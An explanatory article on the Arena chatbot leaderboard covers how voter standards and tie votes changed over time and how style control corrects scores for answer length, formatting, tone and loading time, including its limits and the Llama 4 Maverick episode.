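The rise also appears when the same people vote again. Each voter in the log has a code derived from their network address, which usually corresponds to one person or household. Among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, although this figure comes from fewer than 12,000 votes.

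People who started voting later were also harsher. With each passing month, a new voter's first vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". These people had not voted on the site before, so they had probably become used to better AI elsewhere.

The change also affected different models similarly. Of 18 models with enough votes for a separate estimate, 17 showed a significant rise. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to predict how much harsher voters would be each month. Subtracting this prediction from the votes on each of the 18 models reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Separate faults in individual models would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

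Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as AI improved. Voters were no harsher just after a battle with a better model, so any change in standards was gradual. The votes can't show whether people demanded better answers or just became better at finding mistakes. Either way, a "both are bad" vote from 2024 doesn't mean the same thing as one from 2023.

#### How flat the tie votes were

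The study found no trend in tie votes, but the data don't rule out a moderate one. The 95% interval for the monthly change runs from about −0.5 to 0.3 points, which over 15 months could mean anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 5.

Rising standards should probably have reduced tie votes slightly, because people would now vote "both are bad" on some pairs of answers they once called equally good. If the extra "both are bad" votes had come from ties and decisive votes in proportion to their numbers, tie votes would have fallen by about 0.4 points a month. The interval includes this figure too.

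Whether ties became more common in 2024 depends partly on whether the total includes "both are bad" votes, which rose by about 14 percentage points on the same pairs. If ties did stay at 19% of all votes, their share of votes excluding "both are bad" would have grown from roughly a fifth to a quarter.

### Fewer battles without a winner among newer models

The two versions of Arena's leaderboard from mid-November 2026, with and without ties, allow a rough comparison between generations of models. Subtracting a model's vote count without ties from its count with ties gives the number of its battles that ended in either kind of tie. The plain-text tables don't name the models, but the company, price, licence and number of votes are enough to identify the rows below.

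| Model | Released | Votes with ties | Votes without ties | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-scoring models | 2026 | 357,637 | 270,312 | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 124,742 | 91,037 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 42,962 | 31,094 | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o (May version) | 2024 | 112,881 | 74,322 | 34.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 117,701 | 77,578 | 34.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 156,876 | 103,844 | 33.8% |
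| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 194,909 | 133,332 | 31.6% |

Battles without a winner are clearly less common for the newer models, and today's leaders have fewer of them than the leaders of 2023 did. Arvan's *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs* reports on an early sample of 321 battles between GPT-4 and Claude-v1, then ranked first and second. GPT-4 won 37%, Claude-v1 won 30%, and 33% were ties, which may include "both are bad" votes.

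But this doesn't show that tie votes have become rarer. Most votes on the 2024 models came from different people asking different questions, and these models often faced weaker opponents. In Chen and colleagues' data, 20.4% of votes on the weakest third of pairs were "both are bad", compared with 14.5% on the strongest third, so a model's opponents affect its share of battles without a winner.

#### Separating the two kinds of vote

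"Both are bad" votes have become less common in battles between strong models, according to figures from Arena's Peter Gostev in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). In battles between the top 25 models, 17–20% of votes were "both are bad" before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, and to about 9% in the latest period he showed.

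This is consistent with the finding that voters became harsher, because Chen and colleagues followed models that stayed the same, while the top 25 kept improving. Up to August 2024, better models and harsher voters roughly cancelled out. "Both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Since then, the leading models seem to have improved faster than people's standards have risen. The questions have also changed, as Gostev warned, and the share depends heavily on them. On expert-level software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

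Subtracting Gostev's figures from the shares in the table gives a very rough estimate of tie votes. For the two 2025 models, subtracting 12 percentage points for "both are bad" votes leaves about 15% or 16%. That is a little below the 18.7% that Chen and colleagues found for 2023–24, but Gostev's 12% covers only battles between top models, while the table covers all of each model's battles.

The estimate for the 2026 models is even less certain because battles inside ordinary chats produce no tie votes. These battles lower the share without a winner even if people's opinions haven't changed. The next table shows how large this effect could be, assuming "both are bad" votes make up 9% of the leading models' ordinary battles.

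| Leading models' votes from battles inside chats | Ordinary battles without a winner | Implied share of tie votes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24% | 15% |
| 10% | 27% | 18% |
| 20% | 31% | 22% |

Tie votes could have fallen, stayed the same or risen since 2024, depending on how many votes came from chats. The 2025 models probably collected most of their votes before Arena began counting battles from chats in May 2026, so the chats are unlikely to explain the whole drop in ties between the 2024 and 2025 models. They could explain most of the further drop between 2025 and 2026.

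Strong models may tie slightly more often than others, as the top 20 chatbots did in the older votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed. But this comparison covers a single period, so it doesn't show whether ties are rising. Top chatbots may also have faced closely matched opponents more often.

The newer Arena 140K dataset has about 136,000 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, and it records tie votes and "both are bad" votes separately. It also includes the answers, so a researcher could check whether ties become more common as models' answers grow more alike. But four months is too short to establish a trend. Arena would need to release a longer log that marks the battles inside chats, so that researchers could repeat the comparison of unchanged pairs on today's leading models.

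## Correcting scores for length and formatting

Voters on Arena tend to prefer longer answers and, to a lesser extent, answers with headings, lists and bold text. A model can therefore gain points by writing more, even if the content is no better. Arena's default text ranking tries to remove this advantage with style control, a regression that estimates model scores while holding length and formatting constant. In autumn 2026 the correction cut the gap between first and tenth place by about a quarter and turned several clear leads into statistical ties.

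LMSYS introduced the method in August 2024 in *Does style matter?*, in response to a complaint from users. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus, although many people found the Claude models better in their own work. LMSYS suspected that style was part of the reason. Length is a confounder because, when a model wins often and also writes long answers, readers can't tell from its win rate alone how much of its success comes from the content.

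### The regression step by step

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit starts from a matrix with one row for each battle and one column for each model. In each row, the model on the left gets +1, the model on the right gets −1 and every other model gets 0. A separate list records the winner of each battle. A logistic regression on these data estimates each model's strength.

For style control, LMSYS added four columns to this table. They compare the two answers' length in tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and their numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The last three come from Markdown, the simple markup that chat sites turn into visible formatting. For each feature, LMSYS calculated

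(answer A's count − answer B's count) / (answer A's count + answer B's count).

Dividing by the sum of the two lengths makes the difference proportional. A 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where it is hardly noticeable, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it is large. AlpacaEval, an automatic test that also corrects for length, instead divides the raw difference by its standard deviation and flattens extreme values, so a 20-token difference would count the same in both cases.

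LMSYS then normalised each column, which usually means subtracting the column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a value of 1 is a typical difference for that feature. This makes the effects of length and bold text comparable, even though length counts run into the hundreds and bold text counts are only a few.

Finally, the regression estimates the model strengths and the style effects together:

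chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ₁ − ξ₂ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the strengths of the two models, z₁ to z₄ are the four normalised differences, and γ₁ to γ₄ are the style coefficients, which are the same for every battle. In effect, length gets its own score, just as each model does.

The regression can separate length from strength because neither model in a pair always writes the longer answer. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is longer, the regression attributes the difference to length. The corrected scores predict how often A would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

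### One battle with and without the correction

Suppose models A and B have equal strengths, and A's longer answer wins. The table uses the coefficients that LMSYS published and assumes, for illustration, that each column averages zero and that a typical difference is 0.25 for length and 0.5 for each kind of formatting.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | (A − B)/(A + B) | Normalised | Coefficient | Effect |
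|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 360 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Headers | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Bold elements | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Lists | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The effects add up to 0.304, or 53 points when multiplied by 173.7, the same factor used for model strengths. A's predicted win rate in such battles is 50% without the correction and 57.5% with it.

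Each battle changes the estimated strengths in proportion to how surprising the result is. Without the correction, A's win exceeds the expected result by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With the correction, the difference is only 1 − 0.575 = 0.425, so A gets 15% less credit for winning. If B's short answer had won, B would have received 0.575 instead of 0.5.

The difference becomes visible over many battles. Suppose the two models are compared in 1,000 battles and the style gap is always this large, but A writes the longer answer in only 800 of them.

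| | Battles | A's wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 460 | 57.5% |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 85 | 42.5% |
| All battles | 1,000 | 545 | 54.5% |

A leads by 31 points in the ordinary fit but has no lead in the corrected fit, because the longer response wins 57.5% of the time, whichever model wrote it.

### Length matters much more than formatting

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four style columns, then with formatting alone and with length alone.

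| Columns included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the correction includes length, lists, headers and bold text, a typical difference in length is worth about 43 points, compared with about 5 for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold text. Leaving out length roughly triples the combined effect of formatting, probably because long answers also tend to contain more lists and headers, so the estimate for formatting then includes effects of length. Leaving out formatting hardly changes the coefficient for length.

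By these figures, even slightly longer answers can affect a close ranking. If a typical difference is again 0.25, answers 5% longer than a rival's add about 4 points, which was Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon in mid-November. Answers 40% longer add about 29 points, the gap between first and tenth.

The coefficients come from 2024, but LMArena (2025) found them fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. It also released the token and formatting counts for each of those votes, and its ranking package includes an example of the style-controlled fit, so anyone can check the estimates or try other features.

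### What moved in August 2024

The correction changed the ranking substantially, especially for small models. The next table shows ranks before and after the correction, for all prompts and for the category LMSYS labels as hard. At the time, LMSYS gave the same rank to models it could not separate.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
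| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 → 11 | 11 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell the furthest of these models, which suggests that much of their earlier success came from style. The Claude models rose, as the users who had complained would have expected. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose into a tie for first place with ChatGPT-4o and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its published rank stayed the same for all prompts combined and rose only one place on hard ones.

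Although length has by far the largest coefficient, correcting for formatting sometimes moved a model further in the rankings. Correcting only for length moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while correcting only for formatting moved it to 8th. A model's score changes by the coefficient multiplied by how much its answers usually differ from its opponents'. Claude 3 Opus probably used far less formatting than its opponents but wrote answers that weren't much shorter.

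The two corrections can also cancel each other out. LMSYS ranked the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro 10th without corrections, 8th after correcting for length alone, 13th after correcting for formatting alone, and 10th after correcting for both.

### From an option to the default

Style control began as an alternative to the main ranking and was still one in early 2025. A Hugging Face copy of the leaderboard from that time lists each model's uncorrected rank first and its style-controlled rank beside it. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, is tenth without the correction and eighth with it.

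On 26 August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that style control had become the default for chat by then. Arena later used the same technique of adding columns to correct for position and company biases in battles inside ordinary chats. Arena says its archive of past leaderboards has versions with and without style control for the text, image, search and document arenas.

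The change of default alone could make a model appear to gain or lose dozens of points.

### Current scores with and without the correction

Arena still publishes an uncorrected version of the text leaderboard. The next table compares the uncorrected scores from late October 2026 with the corrected scores from mid-November. Models in the uncorrected version were identified by company, price and vote count. The ranks leave out Gemini 4 Carbon, which was not yet on the October leaderboard.

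| Model | Without style control | Rank | With style control | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,526±7 | 1 | 1,522±5 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,501±8 | 7 | 1,511±6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,516±7 | 2 | 1,507±6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,491±4 | 12 | 1,504±4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,501±3 | 6 | 1,503±3 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,513±6 | 3 | 1,502±5 | 6 |
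| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,490±4 | 13 | 1,501±4 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1,498±4 | 8 | 1,497±4 | 8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 1,491±5 | 10 | 1,497±5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,497±3 | 9 | 1,496±3 | 10 |

Votes cast between the two dates explain some of the changes, but probably not many. Arena published a corrected table between those dates that lists nine of these ten models, all within 4 points of their mid-November scores.

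#### Narrower gaps and more statistical ties

With Carbon left out, style control reduced the gap between first and tenth place from 35 points to 26, and the gap between first and 50th from 75 to 52. The lead of first place over second went from 10 points to 11, with a different model in second place.

Style control, unlike the treatment of ties, changed the score gaps but barely changed the margins of error. For example, the margin is ±4 for Claude Fable 5 and ±3 for Claude Opus 4.6, both with and without style control.

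Correcting for length and formatting makes the leading models harder to separate. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models in the table, about 35 can be separated using the uncorrected scores, but only about 25 using the corrected ones. These counts come from testing each pair by the margin of the difference, without adjusting for multiple comparisons. The true effect of the correction may be slightly larger, because the corrected scores include more votes for the newest models, which should have made those models easier to separate.

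#### Changes in order

Style control also changes the order of models that are not statistically tied. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the older Fable 5 by 22±7 points without it but trails by 2±6 points with it, which is a statistical tie. If length explained the whole change and the 2024 coefficient still applied, Fable 5.1's answers would be about a third longer than Fable 5's.

Correcting the scores can also turn a tie into a clear lead. Fable 5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro both have 1,491 points in the uncorrected version. In the corrected version, Fable 5 has 1,504±4 and MiMo has 1,480±9, a lead of 24±10 points. MiMo had almost the same number of votes in both versions, 4,067 and 4,064, so new votes are unlikely to explain its fall from 11th place to 30th (without Carbon).

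With the correction, two other Anthropic entries, probably different settings of Claude Opus 5, fell from fourth to 18th and from fifth to 15th. An OpenAI model with about 43,000 votes rose from 43rd to 22nd. A buyer shortlisting the top five would have included both Opus 5 entries using the uncorrected list, but Fable 5 and Muse Wonder using the corrected one.

The effect can be even larger outside the top ten. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, had almost the same number of votes in each version.

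| | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,458 | 1,445 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,366 | 1,414 |
| Gemini's lead | 92 | 31 |
| Gemini's win chance | 62.9% | 54.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead shrinks by 61 points. Length alone could account for this if Gemini's answers were usually about twice as long as Claude Opus 4's.

The correction also narrows newer models' lead over older ones. Argon leads Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, by 305 points without the correction and by 245 with it. This suggests that newer models write longer or more heavily formatted answers, and that this accounts for part of their lead in the uncorrected scores.

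### Adding tone and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to the emotional tone of answers, because recent models seemed more expressive than earlier ones. LMArena counted the emoji in each answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the answers into five classes by tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers are enthusiastic or highly encouraging. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, the model bluntly rejects a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

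LMArena added these features to the four existing ones and estimated all the effects together. It then repeated the fit with only tone and emoji.

| Feature | All features | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
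| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

Length was still by far the most important feature, with nearly the same coefficient as in 2024. Voters preferred a positive tone to a neutral one, but emoji made almost no difference after controlling for tone. The effects of neutral and positive tones were larger when length and formatting were left out, so enthusiastic answers probably tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

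LMArena also calculated how often answers with one tone beat answers with another. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost on average to every other tone except negative. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suggests that some users had asked for harsh answers, for instance by telling the model to "roast" them, and voted for the models that complied.

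These win rates exaggerate the effect of tone. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 98 points. The coefficients for tone are much smaller, and even switching an answer from neutral to very positive would probably add a few tens of points at most. The exact figure depends on how LMArena scaled the tone columns. Most of the 98 points probably come from other advantages of the enthusiastic answers, such as their length or the quality of the models that wrote them.

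The extra correction lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which both had an expressive style. It noticeably raised the rank of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a more subdued tone.

### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown also corrects for length and formatting, and adds a correction for how long an answer takes to load. Both answers appear as the models write them, so voters can see which one is slower. The regression also adjusts for any advantage a model gets from being the one the voter was already using.

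Scale AI measures length by the plain difference in token count. When the left-hand answer was 2,000 tokens longer, it won 67% of the time, and when it was 2,000 tokens shorter, it won 20%. If position makes no difference, the longer answer won 67% of these battles, the shorter one won 20%, and the other 13% were ties of either kind. These are raw win rates, so part of the difference may come from better models writing longer answers. Scale AI reports the direction of each style effect in its regression but not the coefficients.

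Voters preferred longer answers and richer formatting, as on Arena. They also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured difference between the answers could also explain the preference.

The next table shows how each correction changed the ranks of some of the 13 models on the leaderboard in September 2025. Models can share a rank.

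| Model | No correction | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Length had the largest effect on the Gemini models, which wrote the longest answers on the platform. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth. It also fell on Arena after style control, from 42nd to 89th (without Carbon). The two platforms have different voters and measure length differently, so this agreement is good evidence that part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's uncorrected score came from style.

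Correcting for loading time lowered the rank of models that reason before they answer. The "Thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh, while the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from fifth to third. For OpenAI's o3, the corrections offset each other. Its answers often lacked Markdown formatting, so correcting for formatting alone raised it from ninth to fifth. Correcting for length or loading time lowered it, and applying all three corrections left it in ninth.

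## What the style correction can miss or remove by mistake

Style control corrects scores accurately only if length and formatting sway voters without making answers more useful. When a longer answer wins because it contains something the shorter one lacks, the correction removes credit the model earned. It also leaves in place any advantage from features it doesn't measure, such as a confident tone. The evidence suggests that both errors happen, but no experiment so far shows how large they are on Arena's own votes.

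### Padding or content

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of Arena's team warned from the start, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, that their analysis was observational and that longer answers might also be better. For example, a model that works through a reasoning question step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right.

In the earlier example of models A and B, A usually wrote the longer answer, and the longer answer won 57.5% of the time. The correction removed A's entire 31-point lead.

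Suppose model A's answers were longer only because they repeated the question and added a closing summary, and voters took the extra length as a sign of effort. If the two models' answers were equally useful, the correction was right to remove A's lead.

Now suppose voters chose the longer answer because the extra length was a worked example or a warning that the shorter answer left out. A gave the more useful answer in most battles, so its lead was real and removing it was a mistake. The votes are identical in both cases, so the regression gives the same result.

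| Why the longer answer wins | Uncorrected lead | Corrected lead | True lead | Longer answer's win rate after editing to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding only | 31 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Half padding, half content | 31 | 0 | 16 | 53.75% |
| Content only | 31 | 0 | 31 | 57.5% |

The last column shows how to tell these cases apart. An editor would rewrite both answers to the same length without changing their content, and new voters would compare the edited versions.

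### Experiments that change the style

An experiment with lawyers comes fairly close to this for length. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better piece was nearly always longer. In a follow-up, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker piece so that it was longer than the better one by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 comparisons with the new versions.

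The lawyers had originally chosen the better piece 70.3% of the time. After the change, they chose it only 43.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that goes with length (L) and a remainder (Q):

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so the better piece would win 57% of the time if both were equally long. Its lead on Arena's scale would shrink from about 150 points to 49. The split between L and Q is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for Q's share of the original advantage.

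As Yang and colleagues point out, the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting may have changed their quality in other ways. The part of the score that varies with length is therefore not necessarily bias.

A regression can't reliably separate the effects of length and quality when the better piece is almost always longer. That was true in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so the votes contained almost no information about how a shorter but better piece would do. Arena's battles are more varied, but if one model nearly always writes more than another, the correction for that pair depends mostly on how voters treated length in other pairs.

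*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared the same content formatted as Markdown and as plain prose. Two people judged 30 pairs and preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, with a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points, so people may have had no preference. On the same pairs, four of the five AI judges chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time.

Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) still recommended that arenas run such experiments.

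### Whether corrected rankings match ability better

If style control removed only bias, corrected rankings should agree more closely with tests of ability that don't use human votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with 127,092 decisive votes on 116 models from compar:IA, the French government's arena. They compared the raw ranking with two corrected ones, the first corrected for formatting and the second also for length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. The fuller correction moved 36 models by at least ten places.

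Both corrections lowered the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. It was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after the correction for formatting and 0.64 after the fuller one. The formatting correction lowered the correlation with all seven ability measures in the study, and the fuller correction lowered it with six.

None of these differences was statistically significant, and each measure covered only 10 to 38 of the models. The results are therefore weak evidence that the correction removes some quality along with the bias, but they are a reason not to assume that a corrected ranking is a better guide to ability.

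Some positions still look more believable after the correction. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. But the comparison with the Epoch index included neither model, so it can't show whether those moves were right.

### How well style predicts a vote

Liu (2026) tested how well style alone predicts the winner in about 98,000 of the battles that Arena released in 2025. The analysis used 11 style features of the answers, including word count, bold text and a score for flattery, and ignored their content. These features ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

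For pairs of models with similar overall win rates, the figure fell to 58.5%. Predictions based on the models' win rates did worse on these pairs, at 53%. Liu concluded that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

That conclusion is too strong. A figure of 58.5% leaves most of the outcome unexplained, and the win rates were bound to predict poorly because Liu had selected pairs of models with similar win rates. Even when two models are equally good, the longer answer in a particular battle may be more useful.

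Liu also found that the coefficient for word count was 0.58 in one-sided matchups and only 0.14 in close ones. Arena's correction uses one length coefficient for every battle, so if length matters less between close competitors, the correction takes too many points from leading models that write long answers. The error is probably smaller than Liu's figures suggest, because word count in Liu's regression can partly stand in for a model's strength, which Arena estimates separately.

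The French study did allow for the models' strength, and found that the effect of style varies. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer answers. Arena's formula already allows for some of this variation, because it divides the difference in length by the two answers' combined length. Bold text went with 30% higher odds when people voted after a single question, but only 7% when they voted after a longer conversation. An average coefficient may therefore overcorrect for bold text in the battles that Arena now runs inside ordinary chats.

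### Confidence, flattery and other unmeasured traits

The four features in Arena's original correction don't cover tone, flattery, confidence, humour or clarity. If confident answers win votes, style control removes that advantage only to the extent that confident answers are also longer or more heavily formatted. The rest of the advantage stays in the model's score and is counted as ability. A trait that raised a model's win rate from 50% to 51% would add about 7 points, more than Gemini 4 Carbon's 4-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in mid-November.

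Voters seem to prefer confident answers. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to label which answer showed more of each trait in 10,000 Arena conversations from summer 2024, then measured how well the labels matched the votes on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Confidence scored 0.10, almost as high as factual correctness at 0.11. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and length 0.16, while admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05.

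A confident tone can also make errors harder to notice. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found in experiments that assertive wording strongly biased people's judgments of whether answers were factually correct.

The evidence on flattery is less clear. Liu's flattery score had no detectable effect on votes, but it was calculated from surface features of the text and may miss subtle flattery, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion.

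The style correction also doesn't measure how varied an answer's vocabulary is. In the French votes, a one-standard-deviation increase in variety went with 17% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 27 points. The same increase in bold text went with 11% higher odds, or about 18 points. Varied vocabulary may partly reflect more specific content, so correcting for it would raise the same problem as correcting for length.

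Clarity and humour are harder to measure. Standard readability formulas added little in the French study, but they are based only on things like word and sentence length, so they can't detect whether an explanation makes sense or a joke is funny.

### Fluent answers with wrong facts

A correction for style can't make up for voters who don't notice errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, accuracy and English. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. They collected judgments from 377 crowd workers and 20 people with at least a master's degree, whom they called experts, and calculated Elo ratings from each group's votes.

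| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct facts but poor grammar, about 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 |

Crowd workers rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which implies they would prefer the long answer about 58% of the time. The experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher than the long ones.

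Correcting for length would have fixed this particular mistake. Across the six types of answer that Wu and Aji tested at both lengths, crowd workers rated the longer version 93 points higher on average. Removing that advantage would put the short correct answers about 38 points ahead of the long false ones.

The style correction would not help with the last row of the table, where crowd workers rated accurate answers in poor English about level with fluent answers containing major errors. Both kinds of answer were about 100 words long, so adjusting for length would not separate them. The experts preferred the accurate answers by 216 points.

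Arena's visitors may judge answers better than these crowd workers, because they ask their own questions and may know more about the subject. Today's leading models also rarely write ungrammatical English, so differences in grammar matter less than they did in 2023. But a wrong answer that sounds fluent and confident can still win a vote if the voter doesn't check it.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

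In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and highlighted its result on LMArena. Maverick had quickly taken second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). But Meta had submitted an experimental version different from the one people could download. The downloadable version ranked lower, as Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later acknowledged on a podcast.

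LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the released version and compared the two sets of answers on the scale from −1 to 1 described above. A score of 1 here means the experimental version's answer showed more of the trait in every pair.

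| Trait | Experimental version compared with released version |
|---|---|
| Longer | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |

Standard style control directly measures only the first two of these traits, so it would leave much of any advantage from enthusiasm or engagement in the experimental version's score. When Arena added tone and emoji to the correction, the experimental version fell in the ranking, but Arena didn't report how it then compared with the released version. It is therefore unknown how much of the gap between the two versions style control closes. Even without any correction, the experimental version ranked ninth, 57 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the ratings LMArena calculated from its April to July 2025 votes.

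LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It promised to update its policies and added the released version to the leaderboard. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from the German technology site heise online. The site noted that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on benchmark tests.

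Zuckerberg said on the same podcast that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025, *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”*).

The case shows that a company can raise a model's rank by tuning it for voters. But the gain may not have come from style alone, because the experimental version's longer answers may also have contained more useful material.

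### Why an imperfect correction may still help

Leaving scores uncorrected also means assuming that every vote a model gains through length reflects quality. In the example of models A and B, the uncorrected score is right only if the extra length is all content, and the corrected score is right only if it is all padding. If it is half content and half padding, both scores are wrong by about 16 points.

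Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings, as Arena does. Argon leads Claude Opus 5.5 in both, so its lead doesn't depend on how the reader regards length. Claude Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 does depend on this, because it disappears after the correction. The true gap between two models may still fall outside the range between the corrected and uncorrected figures, since neither accounts for confidence or other unmeasured traits.

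Style control also removes much of the advantage a company can gain on Arena by making its model's answers longer without improving them. Some companies may respond by making their models more enthusiastic, but Arena can add new features to the regression, as it did with tone and emoji.

Users can also change a model's style more easily than its knowledge or ability, for example by asking for shorter answers.

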